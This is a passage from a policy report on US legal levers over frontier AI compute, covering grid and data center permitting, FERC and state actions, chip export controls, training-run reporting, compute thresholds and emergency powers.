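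Investigators then have to find the caller, who often displays a false number. Each phone company knows only which company passed it the call, so investigators must trace the call back one company at a time. In 2019 Congress told the FCC to register an industry group to do this tracing, and both federal and state investigators use the results.

Federal and state authorities both acted against an operation that made recorded calls about car warranties. The FCC found that it had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. Two of the men behind it, Roy Cox and Michael Jones, were already under lifetime telemarketing bans after lawsuits by Texas and the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2022 Ohio's attorney general sued the operation, and the FCC ordered American phone companies to stop carrying its calls. Calls about car warranties then fell by 99 percent, according to the FCC.

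The order to the phone companies worked much better than penalties against the callers. The FCC fined the operation nearly $300 million in 2023, but it relies on the Justice Department to collect such fines. From 2015 to early 2019, the FCC fined robocallers $208 million and collected $6,790. Total robocalls did not fall, as other callers carried on. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated about 50 billion in 2022 and 53 billion in 2024.

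Cloud companies are in a similar position to phone companies, so an order to them may stop a training run sooner than a lawsuit against the developer would. There are also far fewer large cloud companies than phone companies, which should make tracing easier.

### Canada

Canada dealt with the shared telephone network by putting all of it under federal authority. For most of the twentieth century, provinces regulated most of their own telephone companies, including Alberta Government Telephones, which the province owned. In 1982 a rival, CNCP, asked the federal regulator to order the Alberta company to connect with CNCP's network. In August 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Alberta company came under federal jurisdiction because it joined its network to those of its neighbors and offered calls across Canada and abroad through a national alliance of phone companies. Most American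 phone companies were just as connected, but the 1934 act kept their local service under state control.

The same ruling left a gap in regulation. Alberta had lost the power to regulate its own company, and the judges held that the federal statute then in force did not bind an agent of a provincial government, so the federal regulator could not use the power it had gained. The gap closed after Alberta privatized the company in 1990 and Parliament passed a statute in 1993 that also bound provincially owned companies. Any government that moves authority from one level to another could create the same gap if it ends the old regulator's power before the new one can act.

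Federal control still left cities with some leverage. If a city refuses to let a phone company run a wire along its streets, the company can ask the federal regulator for access, as the law firm Young Anderson's *What is a transmission line* explains. Older mobile networks needed about 13,000 large towers across the country, while full 5G coverage would take an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 small antennas, many of them on city-owned lamp posts and bus shelters. Telus and other carriers wanted the regulator to have the same power to grant access for these antennas, and argued that cities could otherwise become barriers, according to The Wire Report's *Supreme Court rules CRTC cannot grant telcos access to public property* (2025).

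The carriers lost in *Telus Communications Inc. v. Federation of Canadian Municipalities* (2025), by seven votes to two. The statute covered access for a "transmission line", and Justice Moreau held that this meant something like a wire or cable, not an antenna. Parliament had left access for antennas to negotiation between carriers and public authorities. The regulator had also concluded that its power over access did not extend to antennas.

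The city's advantage comes from owning the lamp post, since Canadian cities cannot regulate telecommunications. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped a Quebec town, Châteauguay, from reserving land to block a carrier's tower. American law is stricter with cities that own the poles, because the FCC's 2018 limits on fees and delays apply to them. A city that owns the land, water system or electric utility a data center needs may therefore keep some control over the data center even after Congress preempts local regulation, unless Congress also restricts what cities do as owners.

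## Who controls data center sites and power

A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Its builder needs several approvals, mostly from local and state offices. No single office approves the whole project, and none is responsible for asking how the computers will be used.

### The approvals a gigawatt site needs

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What the officials examine |
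|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Land use, noise, traffic, safety |
| Air permit for generators and turbines | State or local air agency, under federal limits | Emissions |
| Water supply | City utility, water district or state agency | Volume and source |
| Wastewater discharge | State agency in nearly every state, under federal rules | Pollutants and temperature |
| Filling wetlands | US Army Corps of Engineers | Damage to protected waters |
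| Connection to high-voltage lines | Local utility or transmission owner, under rules FERC partly oversees | Whether the lines can carry the load |
| Retail electricity rate | State utility commission, or the board of a public or cooperative utility | Price, contract length, who pays for upgrades |
| On-site power plant | State siting and air agencies, plus the NRC for a reactor | Location, emissions, safety |

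Zoning is usually the first control on where a data center can be built. Some local governments allow data centers "by right" in certain areas, so officials must approve any plan that meets the written rules. Others hold a hearing and a vote on each project. Urbano's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026) reports that Prince William County, Virginia, moved in September 2026 to end by-right building. A vote helps little if officials don't know that the project is a data center. *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports that Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, has published advice on spotting a data center behind a vague description such as "light industrial".

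Counties and cities have only the authority their state gives them, and a legislature can take it back. In 2025 West Virginia exempted certain large data centers from local zoning and noise rules. State commissions set the rates of investor-owned electric utilities, but in most states a city council or a board elected by members sets the rates of public and cooperative utilities. In Memphis, where Colossus 2 stands, the city's utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sets its own rates.

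### The Energy Department's proposal

FERC has long overseen how power plants connect to the interstate grid, but it left the connection of customers mostly to utilities and state commissions. Data centers strained that arrangement. The grid operator PJM forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, 30 of them from data centers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The Chicago utility ComEd told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of added demand by 2040, 6 more than it had forecast a year earlier. Such forecasts are unreliable, partly because a developer may ask several utilities to serve the same project.

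On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for a new rule. FERC would take jurisdiction over connecting loads of 20 megawatts or more directly to the interstate transmission system. It would standardize the process and charge each data center for all the grid upgrades it caused. Wright's department acknowledged that FERC had historically avoided claiming this authority, but argued that connecting a customer is part of providing transmission, which the Federal Power Act makes a federal matter. The department also argued that states would keep control of retail sales and power plant sites.

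State regulators, who had been setting the terms of connection themselves, objected. Those terms largely determine how soon a data center opens and who pays for its lines. The regulators' national association pointed FERC to steps states were already taking. In all, nearly 175 parties filed more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

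### Data centers beside power plants

While that proposal was pending, FERC ruled on co-location, in which a data center connects directly to a power plant beside it. This can save years of waiting for new lines. In November 2024 FERC had refused to let Amazon's data center at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania raise its direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts, and had then asked PJM to justify its rules.

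The dispute was over how much such a site should pay for the grid. Suppose a data center needs 1,000 megawatts and a generator on its side of the meter supplies 900. Under a practice called netting, the site could pay transmission charges on only the remaining 100. But if the generator failed, the site might draw all 1,000 from the grid, over lines that other customers had paid for.

On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's rules on such behind-the-meter power unreasonable. Its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (2025) required PJM to offer co-located sites a choice of services. The site in the example could take ordinary service for its full 1,000 megawatts, reserve 100 megawatts and install equipment that stops it from taking more, or accept service that PJM may interrupt. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out that a site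 that wants full service can open sooner by starting on interruptible power while the utility finishes the upgrades. FERC settled the main terms of these services in June 2026.

States kept their authority over retail sales and power plant sites. A state that lets only the local utility sell power to the public could still bar a data center with a federally approved connection from buying directly from a neighboring power plant.

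### Six orders instead of a rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC set aside the Energy Department's approach, at least temporarily, and issued six show-cause orders, one to each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction. Each order requires the operator to explain why its tariff, which sets out its rates and terms, is lawful, or to propose a better one. None of the orders changed a tariff by itself, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders*.

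FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more and a connection above 69 kilovolts. It excluded co-located sites, which it was handling separately, and let each operator choose a different definition.

FERC's legal reasoning was narrower than Wright's. When a utility requests transmission service to supply a data center, engineers study whether the lines can carry the load and what upgrades they need. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. In the 2016 demand response case, the Supreme Court let FERC regulate practices that directly affect the rates it oversees, and FERC concluded that the study is such a practice. It therefore claimed exclusive authority over the study, which it thought should take 60 to 90 days. States still decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may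 sell power to a data center, and where developers may build one.

This division only partly settles who pays for grid upgrades. FERC proposed that the transmission customer guarantee a minimum payment toward upgrades, but that customer is usually the local utility. If the upgrades for one data center cost $20 million a year and the project collapsed, the guarantee would make the local utility pay, which would protect customers elsewhere in the region. State rules would determine whether the utility then collected the $20 million from the failed developer or from local households. FERC's news release on the orders left it to the states to prevent such cost shifts among retail customers. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not address who pays for grid upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission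 costs*.

Some commissioners left room for FERC to claim more authority later. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would use more of its authority over transmission "if our hand is forced". FERC also kept the Energy Department's proposal open for possible use in regions without a grid operator, which include most of the Southeast.

### What FERC has decided since August

The operators' answers were due on August 17, but FERC allowed requests for a delay of up to 90 days, and major operators filed on November 16. PJM proposed a single one-year review covering both new large loads and new power plants, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, though the review would cover more. Other operators concentrated on customers that can reduce their use, rules for customers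 that bring their own power supply, and clearer information about costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC* (Patel, 2026) counted five operators that had proposed tariff reforms. FERC normally has 60 days to act on a proposed tariff change, so the first decisions should come early in 2027.

PJM wanted to be able to cut power during a shortage to new large customers that had not brought matching generation. On October 9, FERC rejected that plan and most of the rest of PJM's proposal, but accepted its definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The commissioners thought the plan might discriminate among customers and might intrude on retail sales, which the Federal Power Act "leaves to the states alone", as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

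In March 2026, FERC denied a request from PJM's independent market monitor to confirm that PJM may refuse large loads it cannot reliably serve (RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint*, 2026). PJM therefore has no confirmed authority to turn a data center away, and FERC has also rejected PJM's plan to cut off data centers before other customers.

PJM's attempt to buy more power supply also stalled. PJM had fallen short of its reserve targets as data centers grew, and it planned to take offers for extra supply starting September 30. On September 29, FERC suspended the plan for five months and opened a hearing on issues including who should pay. PJM postponed the purchase, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

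FERC has been more assertive about reliability, where its authority is stronger. In July 2024 a line fault in northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, which can destabilize a grid as badly as losing a power plant. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC, the reliability organization, to submit standards for computational loads by December 31 (FERC 2026). In October NERC asked FERC to approve two new registration categories, for the owners and the operators of these loads. An April draft of the criteria would have covered sites of 20 megawatts or more, according to *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, but NERC has since revised it.

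NERC has authority over every user, owner or operator of the main grid, including in Texas (NERC, 2026). Its registry could therefore become a national list of the companies that own and operate big computing sites, but it would not normally include AI developers that rent the machines.

### Texas

Texas can regulate large customers more freely than PJM can because the Texas grid is outside FERC's rate authority, which leaves one legislature in control of both wholesale and retail power. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers with demand of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose duplicate requests that could lead them to withdraw their application.

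During a shortage, ERCOT can have these customers run their backup generators or reduce their use. Those that connect after 2025 must also install equipment that lets their utility cut them off if it has to impose blackouts. FERC objected to PJM's plan because retail service belongs to the states, and Texas is using that authority. Virginia or Ohio could pass a similar law for its own data centers, but a shortage in PJM is regional, so a state that agreed to cut power to its own data centers first would mostly be helping its neighbors.

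ERCOT was reviewing about 300 large-load proposals in 2026. The Texas law screens out applicants that are not serious, but it does not limit how many data centers the state will accept. Texas has begun to penalize companies that violate its water reporting rules, Urbano reported, so the state is willing to enforce at least some disclosure.

### Special tariffs

Other states protect their residents mainly through special electricity tariffs for large customers. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved one for AEP Ohio, the utility serving Columbus. A new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it has reserved, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. A developer that reserves 400 megawatts and uses 100 pays for 340. Requests for power from AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

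In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a separate rate class for Dominion Energy customers of 25 megawatts or more, which takes effect in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation capacity. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Long contracts matter more there because the utility builds power plants that last for decades.

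These tariffs charge for growth but provide no way to decide whether it should happen. A company that expects to earn billions from a model will readily pay for 85 percent of its reserved power.

### Moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary refusal to approve projects, usually while officials write new rules. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

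Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Eight more jurisdictions approved moratoria in the week of September 14, by Urbano's count, and Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to ban data centers permanently. Data Center Watch noted in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that many governments now act before any developer has proposed a project. Acting this early is consistent with Swire's race to undesirability, since a county without restrictions can expect to receive the applications its neighbors have turned away.

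States have been more cautious. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a statewide moratorium. It halts permits for up to a year for data centers drawing 50 megawatts or more. Large projects in the state had requested more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Hochul also wanted developers to contribute to grid upgrades and the state to reconsider their tax breaks. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators in 14 states had introduced restrictions by July.

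In September Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed regulating data centers but not pausing their construction (Willis and Wintrode, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*, 2026). Maryland shares the PJM power grid with Virginia and Pennsylvania, so a pause in Maryland would do little to relieve its electricity customers if the same data centers were built in either of those states.

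### Federal land

The federal government can avoid a county's veto by offering its own land. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make sites available for data centers. The Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Air Force later offered land at five bases.

States keep any power over federal land that federal law does not displace, unless they have given the federal government exclusive jurisdiction, as they have on some military bases. Where a state has done so, it loses most of its authority. State laws in force at the time of the transfer generally stay in effect, but later ones apply only if Congress allows them. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that California could require a permit from a private company mining in a national forest. The majority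 distinguished environmental rules, which a state may apply, from land-use planning, which it assumed federal law might preempt.

A data center company leasing land at Idaho National Laboratory would probably not need a county zoning vote. It would still need an air permit, because Congress has told federal facilities to follow state air and water rules. A federal site therefore protects a project better from local opposition than from state objections to its turbines. The company would also need a grid connection and a retail electricity supplier. Oak Ridge differs in that the Tennessee Valley Authority, not a state commission, sets electricity rates there.

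### What control of power can achieve

Site and power approvals give governments influence over the construction of data centers. Ohio's tariff removed 17 gigawatts of power requests, New York has paused large projects for a year, and a utility can make a developer wait for a transformer. Such measures can slow AI development even if they have nothing to do with AI safety. They have little effect on any one developer, though, because it can build or rent elsewhere.

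The size thresholds can also miss large training runs. With the newest chips, a site just below New York's 50-megawatt limit could still train a model large enough to fall under the state AI laws. Behind-the-meter power further weakens the grid rules, because a site that generates all its own electricity and never connects to the grid is outside FERC's new study process. That leaves only the state and local permits, as the dispute over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, showed.

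FERC's June orders contemplate that large customers install phasor measurement units, which typically record the state of the grid 30 or 60 times a second. That is more than fast enough for the detection method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. As a side effect of the orders, a transmission owner might soon be able to tell that a large training run is under way, though not whose it is. Grid companies keep such data confidential, however, and no law requires them to look for training runs.

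The same orders envision equipment for disconnecting a site remotely, which Texas already requires. With it, the utility could physically halt a training run, but it would have no legal authority to do so on the grounds that a model seemed dangerous, because both the federal and the Texas rules are meant to keep the grid stable. Cutting the power would also stop everyone else's work at the site.

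### Permits with reporting conditions

A county or state could use permits to get information that electricity meters cannot provide. It could approve a data center on condition that the owner report the number of chips installed and notify an official whenever one customer uses enough of them to pass 10^26 FLOP. The owner would have a strong reason to comply, since it cannot move the building and might lose its permit.

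A county would have trouble defending a permit condition that required reports on model training. Zoning authority covers land use, and courts in many states reject conditions that have little to do with a project's effects on its surroundings. A reporting condition would probably fail that test, though one requiring noise monitoring would easily pass. An air agency would have the same problem because its statute is about emissions. Unless the law also covered existing sites, a new condition would apply only when an owner next needed a permit, so most of the frontier compute in use today would not be subject to it for years.

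A state legislature can pass a law, separate from zoning, that requires reports from every large data center in the state, old or new. It could tie this requirement to electricity service, as Texas did when it made large electricity customers disclose their backup generators. A data center's owner may not know what its customers are training, so the law would have to require those customers to tell either the owner or the state.

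The federal government could do something similar as a landlord. President Biden's January 2025 order called for companies using federal sites to help the government evaluate the security risks of models developed there. The government can put such terms in a lease without creating a new regulator, and a company that dislikes them can build elsewhere. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, so such terms now depend on the government's willingness to ask for them. Even under the order, they would have applied only to the few developers that chose federal land.

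## Who tracks chips and training runs

Of the five oversight jobs, the federal government is most active in controlling where chips go. Its rules cover chips that leave the country. Once a company installs chips in an American data center, no federal office tracks them or the models users train on them.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export goods with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on applications. States have no comparable power. In 2000, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions.

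The chip rules have changed with each administration and sometimes within one. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have capped chip imports for most countries and restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026, with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case.

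In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent them in third countries. Since November 19, an exporter has needed a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

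An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP at 35 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The federal limit for Chinese customers abroad is therefore far lower than the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

The rule counts the chips in linked data centers together, so an owner cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. It also applies if an owner starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally rescinded most of the Biden framework, including the export category for model weights.

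To comply with export controls, chip exporters and foreign data center owners have to find out who their large customers are and where the customers' parent companies are based. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is short of staff to check this. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

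BIS also seems to have had little say in its newest rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### The defense bill and chip location

An administration can undo regulations it no longer wants, but Congress is now close to putting some of the chip limits into a statute through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a chip measure from that year's bill. In July 2026 senators moved to add three others to the new bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). One was the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

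By October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Her former company, Megaspeed, was an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus on limiting exports was developing, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

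The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reports in *Congress steps toward tighter curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) that House and Senate leaders agreed to put all three measures in the final bill. It says Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last they needed, accepted the measures on December 3. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
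| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines for China, after talks with allies |

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. This would shift power from the president, who has so far decided alone whether to loosen or tighten the rules.

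One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers can often establish which country the chip is in. A slow reply proves little, since network delays can make a nearby chip look distant.

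Nvidia and others in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. But a few days before Scott's decision, Nvidia said it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. Companies that rent out chips already need to know where their equipment is, so the remaining difficulty is mostly with buyers who want to hide their chips.

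The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips. If a smuggler bought servers in Texas and shipped them abroad under a false label, location tracking would help only if Nvidia had also built it into the chips it sold in the United States. A location check also would not show what a chip was computing.

### Training-run reports from 2023 to 2025

For a little under 15 months, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters to the federal government. A developer that was training, or planned to train, a model above the order's 10^26 threshold had to describe the run, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained nothing on it themselves.

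The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second in one data center with fast connections between the machines. That is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 25,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Together the two reports would have given an official the FLOP count, the developer's name and the sites capable of such a run, which permits and electricity meters don't provide.

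President Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industries that national defense depends on. BIS had long used the act to survey sectors such as shipbuilding. Critics argued that continuous reports on commercial research went well beyond the act's original purpose of securing supplies during the Korean War, but no court settled the question.

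In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, covering large training runs and clusters that companies already had or planned within six months. BIS had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

In January 2024 Commerce made a second proposal, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal grew out of an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously.

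Commerce never issued a final version of the rule. Even if it had, the rule would have missed most frontier training, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American customers. Ansari (2026) pointed out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer could also split its work among several cloud companies.

Ansari found that cloud companies already record the type of chip, the chip-hours used and the network connections to bill their customers, so technical limits do not explain the missing reports. Software trained on similar data has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody was trying to deceive it. Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total approaches a legal threshold. The companies would not need to look at the customer's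 data or code.

### What federal law requires now

No federal law in force in December 2026 requires a data center operator to report a customer's training run. State laws on frontier AI don't require this either, because their duties fall on developers. NERC's new registry would not normally include developers that rent chips. The November export rule requires companies to look into some customers of data centers abroad. A developer that rents 100,000 chips in Ohio can finish a training run before anyone in the federal government hears of it, unless the developer chooses to tell them.

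The federal government learns about frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency, and tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release.

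CAISI has no power to demand a model, inspect a data center or delay a release. President Trump's June 2026 order on model testing also left participation voluntary. Companies that take part can choose when to hand over a model, usually after training, so testing can help check safety practices but does little to show who is training what. Britain's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers.

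CAISI is small for the job. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 cost to train, and it has had a few dozen staff. Britain began its own institute with £100 million. On the four tests, CAISI has some skill and some information but no legal reach. More staff would help it test models faster, but only Congress can give it the right to see a model that a company wants to withhold.

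### Why a fixed threshold loses accuracy

A new reporting law would probably use a compute threshold again. Better algorithms already let developers match last year's frontier models with less compute, and other changes in model development make the compute count less certain.

Developers used to get most of their gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In 2024 they began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Much of the computing in this stage goes into producing the attempts, which uses chips much as serving customers does. A developer could report a smaller run by leaving that work out of the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model.

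Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer could train a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then use its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25. The smaller model would fall well below the American threshold, although it would have learned much of what the larger one can do. Executive Order 14110 did not say whether the first run counted toward the second. If it does count, lawmakers have to decide how to treat a company that distills another company's model without knowing how much compute was used to train it.

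In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected compute thresholds to fail because companies seemed to be running out of useful text and pretraining might soon stop producing better models. Many more companies could then compete near the frontier, and regulators could no longer find the important ones by looking for the biggest training runs.

In November 2026, the evaluation group METR analyzed OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* reports that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relationship between compute and error would suggest a slowdown. Pretraining is still improving models, and by more than the larger runs explain. This also makes a compute threshold less reliable, since two models trained with the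 same number of FLOP in 2025 and 2026 may differ greatly in what they can do.

Lawmakers can reduce the damage by letting an agency change the threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold and classify a model as risky for other reasons. Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to replace its thresholds with better ones. Caputo recommended also monitoring other inputs, including data and the compute that models use while answering. All of these measures need an agency with technical staff and a legal mandate, and the United States currently has no agency with both for this purpose.

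Governments also have to rely on developers' own FLOP counts, as Ansari found with the EU, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary system. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Until then, the cheapest check is to compare a developer's figure with the cloud company's billing records, which requires a law that gives an official access to both.

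### The dispute with Anthropic

The federal government has used strong powers against an AI developer, but in a dispute over how the military could use the developer's product. In early 2026, the Defense Department was negotiating terms for using Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems.

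The government argued that the military must be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that elected officials, not a vendor, should decide how. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since the company might change how they behaved. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing the company for its views on how the military should use AI.

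The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have split on them. In August a federal court in California held that the designation under one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other, 2–1, with the majority accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

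The designation was a purchasing decision, not a safety regulation, and it did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to others. But the case matters for anyone who wants to give Washington more power over training runs. A developer that had recently fought the government over a contract might suspect that an order to stop training was revenge, and a judge might agree. A safety regulator would also want developers to keep the ability to correct or restrict their models, and the government told the court that this ability was a danger.

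Congress faced a related conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear reactors and licensed them, and split the agency in 1974 partly for that reason. Developers would more easily trust an AI overseer that had no part in buying models for the military, and a defense secretary would have more trouble using it for the department's own ends.

### Powers that could stop a run today

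No federal statute was written to halt a dangerous training run, and bills that would create that power have not become law. To stop a run now, officials would have to use emergency laws that Congress passed for other purposes.

| Law | What the president or an agency can do | The difficulty with a run in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad | The transaction must involve a foreign interest |
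| Defense Production Act | Make companies put government orders first, and allocate materials and facilities for national defense | Its purpose is to secure supplies, not to stop work |
| Communications Act, section 606 | Close wire communication facilities during war or a threat of war | It reaches networks more clearly than computers |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity | The emergency must concern electricity |

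The first two are the most plausible. Most frontier developers have foreign investors or customers, so government lawyers could probably find the foreign interest that the economic powers act requires. They would still have to explain how an American company's training run was a threat from abroad. The act also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would argue that the exemption covers them too.

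Under the Defense Production Act, the president might order a cloud company to give its chips to a military project, displacing an AI developer that was using them for a training run. That would be an indirect way to stop the run, and the developer could resume it at another cloud company. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict chip exports immediately by sending a company a letter that imposes a license requirement, without first publishing a rule. In August 2022 it used such letters to stop Nvidia's sales of its best chips to China. No agency has a similar tool for chips already in the United States.

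A president might also act first and let the courts decide later. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, though no statute authorized it. A trial judge ruled against him within three weeks, but an appeals court let the seizure continue until the Supreme Court ended it in June, about eight weeks after it began. A stop order that lasted as long could delay a training run by more time than the run needed, even if the developer won in court.

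## What states can require of frontier developers

No federal law requires a developer to explain how it manages the dangers of its models or to report a serious failure. Three states have passed laws that do. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois does not require safety plans and audits until 2028. All three laws regulate developers, not chips, data centers or power.

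### Three laws from one template

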